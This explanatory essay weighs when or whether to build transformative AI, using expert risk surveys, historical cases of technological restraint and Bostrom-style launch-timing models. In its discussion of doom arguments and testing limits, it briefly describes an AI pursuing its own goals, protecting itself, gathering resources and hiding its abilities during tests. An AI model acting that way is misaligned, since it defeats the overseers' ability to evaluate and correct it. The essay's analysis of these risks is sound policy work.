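# Deciding whether and when to develop transformative AI under deep uncertainty

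## What is being decided, and why are the odds unknown?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It includes what many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches skilled professionals at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best of them. Several companies are trying to build transformative AI. If they succeed, it might cure most diseases and greatly lengthen human life. It might also kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Someone therefore has to decide whether and when to build it, and nobody can estimate the chances of a good or bad outcome in a way the other parties accept.

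The decision is still open in 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech site SMARTmania. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that the two were racing to build systems they could not fully control, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

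### The options

One option is never to develop transformative AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for something close to this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which proposes a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. In practice, this most prominent case for a ban is also a case for extreme delay, because even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

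More moderate forms of delay hold back development or deployment for some years, or until research has made the technology safer. A deliberate halt of this kind is a pause, whoever imposes it. Another option is to proceed but slow down at chosen points. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom prefers moving quickly until the capability exists and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The remaining option is full speed, which means deploying each system as soon as it works.

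Simple models of this decision treat large-scale deployment as a single event, the launch. Bostrom uses this simplification but grants that real deployment may be gradual and spread across the economy. Treating the launch as one event makes two quantities easy to define. Launch risk is the probability that launching at a given date ends in catastrophe. Background risk is the yearly danger from everything else, which in some models includes ordinary mortality.

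### No safe baseline

Bostrom argues that not launching superintelligence is also risky, and he compares humanity to a heart patient weighing a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, he writes, about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million deaths a year, close to the total for the whole world. The figure is best read as an upper limit on how many ordinary deaths a delay would allow, because AI would have to prevent nearly all deaths to save that many people. But even if it prevented only a tenth of them, a year's delay would still mean about 6 million deaths that could have been avoided.

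Civilisation also faces risks that don't come from AI. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen recalls that on at least two occasions one person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange, and he expects bioengineering to put comparable destruction within reach of much smaller groups. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. For a world where AI advances slowly, the median expert attributed only about 30% of the total danger to AI (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). On that view, most of the danger would remain even if AI stayed a modest tool.

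The path with transformative AI differs from the path without it because its harm could be irreversible. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. However many people die of disease in a given year, the survivors can still change course the next, but nobody could do so after extinction or a permanent loss of control.

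### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Decision theorists reserve the word risk for situations with known odds, such as those faced by a casino or an insurer with good mortality tables. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight contrasted risk with uncertainty, where no one can measure the odds because there are no similar cases to count. Launching a superintelligence is a case of uncertainty, because no one has ever done it.

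Later writers sharpened the distinction. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, in *Deep Uncertainty*, separate the uncertainties that probabilities can handle from those that they cannot, and put two things in the latter group: doubt about the structure of the model itself, and cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. They consider these the more important kinds and the harder to deal with. The standard definition comes from three analysts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. According to Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, deep uncertainty exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one or more of the following:

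- the conceptual model that relates the main forces shaping the future;
- the probability distributions over the key variables in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

This goes beyond Knight in two respects. It includes uncertainty about values, which a person can have even when the facts are clear. It also includes disagreement. If one official puts the probability of disaster at 2% and another puts it at 50%, each could work out a best policy alone, but together they face deep uncertainty because they have no agreed probability to use in the calculation. RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, therefore warns against the usual procedure of predicting the future and then acting on the prediction.

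All three parts of the definition hold for transformative AI.

Nielsen uses Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear test, to illustrate how an expert model can fail. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons because they believed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. The actual yield was 15 megatons. A careful probability distribution built on their model would also have been wrong, because the model left out the relevant physics.

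People disagree about what would make AI dangerous. The most familiar account is loss of control, in which a very capable system pursues its own goals and destroys people because that is convenient. On this account, research that makes systems do what their users intend removes much of the danger. Nielsen treats loss of control as a special case of a wider problem. He argues that AI that speeds up science will also speed up the discovery of destructive technologies, perhaps including some that are cheap and easy to make, and that an obedient system can find those too. Waiting a decade while researchers work on making AI controllable would cut launch risk sharply if the familiar account is complete, but much less if Nielsen is right.

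Researchers also disagree about speed. Some expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better systems, and the cycle accelerates. Programs can already propose and test changes to themselves, but according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), such results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. The question is open enough that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and many universities wrote a joint paper about it, Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

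*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in the institute's panel forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to the uncertainty each expert expressed individually. More polling would not obviously resolve either.

People can agree on every fact and still choose opposite policies because they have different values. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, while the impersonal view also counts people who may or may not come to exist. Suppose that a ten-year delay would lower launch risk by one percentage point, and that a successful launch would end ordinary deaths. About 620 million people would then die during the delay, while the lower risk would save 80 million lives on average (1% of about eight billion people). The person-affecting view therefore favors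 launching without the delay. The impersonal view favors delay because the lower risk also protects every later generation. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view, but it notes that his earlier work found even very long delays could be best by the impersonal standard if they lower existential risk.

### What experts estimate

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It gathered its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The Forecasting Research Institute has a smaller panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers,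 economists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting contests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the results of a Delphi study, in which 272 international experts rated the same questions over several rounds.

| Source | When asked | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Future AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
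| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | Outcomes such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks |

The rows measure different events. A disaster that killed a million people would count in the Delphi study, but the institute's threshold is about 800 times higher. This explains how experts can consider the Delphi study's event likely within five years and the institute's remote. The institute's median expert gave its more severe event only a 1% chance by 2030, even with rapid progress. The same panel's median was 62% by 2050 for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

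Averages also hide how widely the answers vary. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers in the AI Impacts data answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. There is no consensus in these answers, but Hanania slightly overstates the disagreement when he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, since 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

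Some insiders give higher odds. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, according to SMARTmania. Both were interviewed for a series by the non-profit Palisade Research, which acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Selection can change such figures considerably. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)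 attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the wording and the time between the two surveys.

Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive vary at least as widely. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

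Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, their answer was 2098. The two events are nearly the same, and the 56-year gap has no agreed explanation.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses explicit models rather than polls, and its dates have moved repeatedly. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, it forecast the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had implied. By August 2026, its timelines had shortened slightly, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its November 2026 update, listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Forecasts that change this much within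 a year are a poor basis for any plan that depends on the date being right.

### What the estimates can support

These percentages are judgements about something without precedent, not measured frequencies. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts itself warns that even experts may not be accurate about such things. The wording of a question also changes the answers, a problem that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds in expert surveys generally. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies to critics in general that misconceptions have led people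 to underrate the method. But only about a tenth of those invited answered the latest round, researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, and the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of one early question after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that it had misdescribed what the forecasters were predicting. Its AGI date of 2050 needs to be described with the same care, because it is a forecast of when most panelists will agree that AGI exists.

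With those cautions, the figures support the modest conclusion that a large share of the people who know the technology consider a civilisation-scale disaster likely enough to plan for. Anyone who sets the chance at zero needs an argument that these people have missed. The institute's panel also expects about five times as much danger in its rapid-progress scenario as in its slow one. This is weaker evidence for slowing down than it looks, because AI remains an assistant to human workers in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best of them in the rapid one. The comparison is therefore largely between having transformative AI by 2030 and not having it.

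The surveys do not show that researchers agree on a policy. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted in the two years between the surveys, but they used different samples and questions, so comparing them cannot establish that it did.

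Using these numbers to choose a launch date is also difficult. The choice depends on the launch risk at each possible date and how quickly research would reduce it, but a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 combines launch risk with the chance that anyone launches at all and with guesses about how governments will respond. A researcher who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, and a 50% chance that nobody ever launches, has implied a launch risk of 20%. The institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will block the initial release of some AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so the panel's catastrophe figures probably already assume some restraint.

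## Why does neither technical feasibility nor moral fear settle the choice?

Deciding whether to build transformative AI requires comparing the options, even with estimates this poor. Two opposing arguments skip that comparison. A popular one is that people can build the technology, so they will, so they should. The other is that nobody should build a technology that might kill everyone, whatever its potential benefits.

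### The inevitability argument

Spelled out, the argument from feasibility has three steps:

1. It is possible to build transformative AI.
2. Someone will therefore build it.
3. We should therefore build it.

The claim that transformative AI is possible is about nature and engineering, and many opponents of AI development accept it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, derives it from the assumptions that evolution did not bring humans anywhere near the highest possible intelligence and that thinking is information processing that a computer could do as well as a brain. He treats this possibility as a reason for alarm.

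The forecast that someone will build transformative AI is a claim about human behaviour. Häggström quotes a 2019 remark by Sam Altman that "technology happens because it is possible", which echoes Robert Oppenheimer's remark about scientific discovery. *Are technologies inevitable* makes a more careful case, weighing considerations on both sides. Inventors mostly combine earlier inventions, so the number of possible technologies is enormous, and inventors have explored them haphazardly. But only a small share of these technologies may be useful, and people may reach the same regularities of nature by many routes. General intelligence is a strong candidate for that useful share, because it would help with nearly every task people pay for.

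Nielsen argues that almost none of the many possible technologies will ever exist, so the ideas and institutions that guide invention matter a great deal. His argument is persuasive about technology in general, but less so about transformative AI, which several rich companies are already trying to build. It does suggest that the kind of AI they build, and the defences in place when it arrives, are still undecided.

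Even a correct forecast that someone will build transformative AI would not show that anyone should. Someone will certainly commit fraud next year, and that is no reason to commit it. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann: "What could be done, of course, is no index to what should be done." Getting from "will" to "should" requires another premise, usually that a careful developer would do better than the careless rival who would otherwise get there first. That may be true, but it is a claim about strategy that needs its own evidence. The forecast also leaves the date open, because even if someone is bound to launch eventually, the launch could come in 2030 or in 2050.

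Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's observation that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences, whether or not it is correct. A government that considers a technology unstoppable has little reason to spend money or political capital on trying to stop it.

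### Technologies that people held back

People do not always build what they can. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas lists dozens of abandoned technologies. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. Governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that states planned but never built.

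He attributes the early decline of electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes he cites are better evidence, since the weapons were feasible and strategically valuable. But restraint by most countries did not stop several others from building the bomb. If a single launch of superintelligence could endanger everyone, restraint by all but one developer would not be enough.

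The case that people most often compare with AI is recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different species that researchers developed in the early 1970s. Some feared that they might accidentally turn harmless gut bacteria into carriers of cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. On 26 July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to stop such work until an international conference had assessed the dangers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium.

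About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched precautions to danger. The riskiest experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal.

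Asilomar shows that scientists can stop doing something they know how to do. But the researchers there agreed in principle to resume after only seven months, and they had always intended the halt to be temporary. They also had an interest in restraining themselves. *Trust in Science* cites Berg's recollection that researchers feared a public debate would bring crippling restrictions. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, a power no single funder has over AI companies.

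Human reproductive cloning is a better test of lasting restraint. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, the journal Nature called human cloning inevitable, as Qatar Tribune's *Say no to human clones* recalls. A later United Nations University analysis, covered in Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*, urged governments to outlaw cloning or prepare to protect clones from abuse. Scientists then overcame the technical obstacles. One group cloned human embryos in 2013, and another reported the first cloned monkeys in 2018, with two live births from about 80 embryos. Yet in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), the Stanford law professor Henry Greely wrote that he knew of nobody who had produced a cloned baby, and that apparently nobody had even tried since the embryo work succeeded. Many countries had never banned it. A group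 called Clonaid had earlier claimed 14 cloned children, but it refused independent tests and few people believed it.

Greely calls the absence of human clones a mystery. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Will ‘common sense’ keep us from making human clones?*, the biologist Robin Lovell-Badge offers a simple explanation: "No one's really suggested any good reason for doing it." Even the medical case for cloned embryos weakened once researchers could make similar stem cells from a patient's skin.

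The explanation does not apply to AI, which has many obvious uses. Maas identifies three things that contributed to past restraint: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He finds all three weaker or absent for AI. For example, companies can sell each generation of AI systems while they build the next.

Gene editing is a less reassuring precedent. Greely recalls that in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited embryos that became babies, for which he later went to prison. His defection led to the birth of three children, but a single defection with superintelligence might affect everyone. These histories refute the claim that feasible technologies always get built, but they only modestly support the hope that everyone will hold back from building superintelligence.

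### The case from fear

Other people reason from the size of the possible loss. The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, gave bad prognoses priority over good ones. The reason for such a rule is that people who wrongly pass up a benefit can often claim it later, but nobody can recover from extinction.

Jonas also defended those who raise alarms. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes his remark that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", which makes it unfair to mock the prophets when the doom does not arrive. That is reasonable, but it makes warnings hard to judge in hindsight, because no disaster happens whether the warning worked or was a false alarm. The recombinant DNA scare looks mostly like a false alarm, since researchers went on to do the experiments and found little danger.

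The strong precautionary principle makes this attitude a legal standard. Under it, anyone who creates a potential risk must show that the activity is safe, and governments should regulate the activity even if no one can show that serious harm is likely. A weaker version only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Under the strong version, the great uncertainty about AI would itself be a reason to hold it back.

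Häggström imagines a taxi driver who approaches an opening drawbridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5. He acknowledges that an AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but argues that it could also kill eight billion people rather than four, that nobody knows the odds, and that Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people he would put at risk. He concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety is morally impermissible.

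Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their case for a ban on a stronger factual claim. As Bostrom summarises it, they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom and want a treaty against it with no end date. In Häggström's sketch of the reasoning behind such pessimism, almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very capable system need not care about people. Almost any goal also gives a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, which could bring it into conflict with people. If nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the right goals, its builders' intentions and nationality make no difference, so a ban that exempted one country would fail.

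If those who expect near-certain doom are right, an ordinary weighing of risks and benefits would support a ban without any special rule about fear. Even in Bostrom's model, which often favours an early launch, the best choice is never to launch when the initial risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it. The dispute is therefore about the probability of doom, which most surveyed researchers put far below near-certainty.

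### What chance of total loss is acceptable?

This question has a precedent. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Häggström writes that most thought it would not, and three of them were asked to look more closely. They concluded in their report that ignition was very unlikely, but ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

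Häggström says that the Trinity test of July 1945 went ahead despite this inconclusiveness. However, the report he cites dates from 1946, after the test, and Nielsen describes it as a study of the thermonuclear bombs that came later. The precedent still holds, because if experts still wanted further work a year later, those in charge in 1945 could not have been certain, and they did not ask the rest of humanity for permission.

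The report also shows why a very small calculated risk is hard to take at face value. The calculation itself may be wrong, so the overall chance of catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made such a mistake when they overlooked a reaction in lithium. Nielsen is glad that the physicists were wrong about lithium and not about the nitrogen in the air.

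Häggström would not object to a one in 10³⁰ risk of global catastrophe, which is far smaller than the risk of setting one off by crossing the street. A risk of one in a million is harder to dismiss. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. He does not treat this as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

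The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person choose a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept from continued AI development. He set his own at 2%, which is 160 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Häggström does not give his own number but puts it far below the current risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He also warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would exceed 50% after 35 releases.

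The larger problem with a fixed limit is that the acceptable risk depends on the benefit. It would be absurd to accept a 1% chance of death to save five minutes in a taxi, but sensible to accept it for an operation that cures a fatal disease. Aaronson himself defends his 2% figure by arguing that AI might save humanity from other dangers. The figure depends on a comparison between futures with and without AI, so it cannot replace that comparison.

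The ignition case is also easier to assess than AI. The physicists had a theory from which they could calculate the danger, and whether a given kind of bomb can ignite the air is a fixed fact about nature. Each more capable AI system is a new object, so surviving one release is weaker evidence about the next. Häggström would require developers to prove before deployment that the risk is small, but he doubts that current tests could prove this. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a system will meet. A clever system might hide its abilities during a test. Testers also have to use the system before anyone knows whether it is safe.

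### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the principle because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Applied consistently, it forbids both regulation and inaction, so he calls it "literally paralyzing". It would forbid launching a superintelligence, because nobody can prove that the launch is safe. It would also forbid a ban, because a world without superintelligence might still suffer nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and people would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Jonas's rule has the same problem, because launching and banning both have a bad prognosis.

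Defenders of precaution can answer that builders are responsible for harm they cause, whereas nobody causes ageing. The precautionary principle would then again count against launching, which would need a justification that abstaining would not. This argument works better for a private company than for a government, because a state that prohibits a cure has also done something to the people who die without it.

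The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that precaution needs limits, but he distrusts cost-benefit analysis under great uncertainty. Writing about climate change, Gardiner (2004) describes how discounting, the practice of giving future losses less weight, can make a catastrophe count for almost nothing. In one of his examples, all the real estate in Denmark is worth about $238 billion, but at a discount rate of 5% a year, losing it in 500 years would count today as a loss of $6.

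His alternative, set out in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), confines strong precaution to situations that meet certain conditions:

- the probabilities are unknown or unreliable;
- the decision-makers care little about gains above a minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

When these conditions hold, it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The conditions do not apply to every risk, so they avoid the paralysis Sunstein describes. They also provide a test for AI.

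The expert surveys show that the probabilities are unreliable, some more than others. Statisticians can predict quite accurately how many people will die of ordinary causes during a ten-year pause, but no one can say with similar confidence how much the pause would lower the risk of launching transformative AI.

The condition about gains mostly fails. An end to most disease would be an enormous gain, and abstaining does not guarantee an acceptable minimum to someone who is 80 or gravely ill. How badly the condition fails depends on the option and on whose interests count. On the impersonal view, a pause of a few decades loses little compared with the whole future, provided civilisation survives the wait, so caution seems to support delay better than a permanent ban. The condition would also come closer to holding if narrower AI tools could provide most of the medical benefits, since people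 would then give up little by not going further.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, so launching meets the last condition. But the cautious option is supposed to avoid such outcomes, and a world without transformative AI could still destroy itself with nuclear or biological weapons. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case therefore does not clearly favour abstention.

Gardiner's conditions therefore support caution about particular launches, especially where delay does little harm and safety is improving, but they do not show that nobody should ever build transformative AI. Some philosophers doubt that these conditions state the precautionary principle correctly. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a varied set of practices, like those used in navigation, captures people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's single rule.

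### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares AI development to heart surgery and considers critics' comparison to Russian roulette misleading. In his example, a patient with advanced coronary disease can expect to live several more months, with a risk of death that rises over time. An operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it will add many years of better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how soon the patient would otherwise die, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may become available.

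The comparisons differ most in what they assume about the person at risk. A roulette player is healthy and loses nothing by putting down the gun, so almost any chance of death is too high, whereas Bostrom's heart patient is already dying. A person of 85 resembles that patient, but a healthy person of 20 can probably wait for a better surgeon. On average, the need is much less urgent than the surgery comparison suggests, because in Bostrom's own model, people alive today would live another 40 years without superintelligence. Humanity as a whole faces serious dangers, but it is not dying as the patient is, because new generations replace those who die.

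Comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette or to surgery suggests that the odds are known. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has a definite risk, and a surgeon can estimate the risk from the records of earlier patients. A closer comparison would be the first operation of its kind, with surgeons disagreeing about whether it kills one patient in a hundred or nearly all of them.

The surgery and roulette comparisons are also weak on consent. A patient agrees to surgery and a roulette player picks up the gun, but a handful of companies could launch superintelligence on behalf of eight billion people. Häggström's taxi is a better comparison here. He concedes that medical consent does not transfer easily to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead, but without one, some people bear risks they never accepted. He asks instead for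 collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A permanent ban would raise a similar difficulty, since some of those who died waiting for a cure would have accepted the risk of developing superintelligence.

Neither comparison counts people not yet born. A launch that kills everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing, whereas the rest of humanity carries on if a heart patient dies in surgery. Bostrom's person-affecting view leaves this loss out. To show how much it could matter, Häggström cites one of Bostrom's earlier estimates, of 10¹⁶ possible future people on Earth. Counting them raises the expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction from 8,000 lives to 10 billion. Häggström prefers not to rely on such figures because he considers the danger to people alive today reason enough to act.

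The surgery comparison is still the more useful of the two because it makes people ask what happens if they refuse, but it doesn't show that the operation is a good idea. A surgeon would be reckless to recommend an operation only because it was possible, or to refuse every operation that could kill the patient.

Feasibility determines which options are available. If no one could enforce a global ban, for example, permanent abstention would not be one of them. Fear is a sign of how much weight a possible loss should get, and *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how a decision rule can pay extra attention to the worst cases without ignoring the rest. But however heavily we weigh extinction, ranking a launch in 2030 against one in 2040 also requires the launch risk at each date and the number of people who would die in the years between.

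## How can the best time to launch be calculated?

Choosing between launch dates is an optimisation problem, which means searching the available options for the one that scores highest on a stated measure. Anyone who sets up such a problem has to specify:

- who decides (in the simplest models, one planner acting for everyone);
- the options, which here are launching now, in some later year, or never;
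- the states of the world that the planner cannot choose, such as whether a launched system turns out to be safe;
- the objective, which might be expected years of life or the chance that civilisation survives;
- the constraints, such as the fact that nobody can launch a system that doesn't exist yet;
- the information the planner has now and might gain by waiting.

The models below make deliberately simple assumptions about these parts. They cannot settle the date, because they need probabilities that nobody agrees on, but they show which quantities matter and how far the best date moves when one of them changes.

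### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

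(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The general condition, which also allows for a change in the quality of life, is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are hazard rates, meaning a person's chance of dying per unit of time, given that they are still alive. The rate is m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful launch. When the rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, so 40 years corresponds to 2.5% a year. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after launch.

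Bostrom gives these limits on launch risk:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life no better than now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, AI adds 20 years to life, perhaps because it cures many diseases but does not affect ageing. The limit then drops from 97% to 33%, so the famous figure is high mainly because of an assumption about ageing.

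These limits are break-even points. At a launch risk of 97%, launching is on average about as good as never launching, but only because of the 3% chance of an enormously long life. The test also leaves out later launch dates, so a launch risk of 96% would pass even if one more year of research could cut it to 50%.

### Background risk against launch risk

Adding time to the problem makes waiting an option. Among the earlier work that Bostrom reviews is a minimal timing model that Binder published in 2021. Binder's planner cares only about whether humanity reaches a safe future. Each year, civilisation has some chance of being destroyed by something other than AI, and a safe superintelligence would end that danger for good. For a launch at time t,

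P(safe future) = P(civilisation survives until t) × P(launch at t goes well)

Waiting lowers the chance of surviving until launch and, as long as safety research makes progress, raises the chance that the launch goes well. The best time to launch is when one more year would raise the chance of a good launch by the same proportion as it lowers the chance of surviving until then.

If the background risk is a constant λ per year and launch risk falls at a steady proportional rate r, the best time to launch is when launch risk has fallen to λ/(λ + r). If λ is 0.1% and launch risk falls by 10% a year, the planner should launch when the risk is down to about 1%, which takes about 38 years from a starting risk of 50%. With a background risk of 1% a year, the planner should accept a launch risk of about 9%. A government that fears for its own survival in a nuclear war might use the higher background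 risk, and so launch earlier than would be best for humanity.

If the background risk never goes away, launching eventually is always better in the model than never launching, however dangerous the system is, because a civilisation that waits forever is certain to be destroyed. This result assumes that only superintelligence can reduce the background risk.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) roughly estimates how both sides of this trade-off affect the chance of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He distinguishes state risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, such as the first superintelligence, which come with a single transition.

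McAleese bases the state risks on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of existential catastrophe at about one in 1,000 per century for nuclear war and the same for climate change. All the state risks together come to about 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

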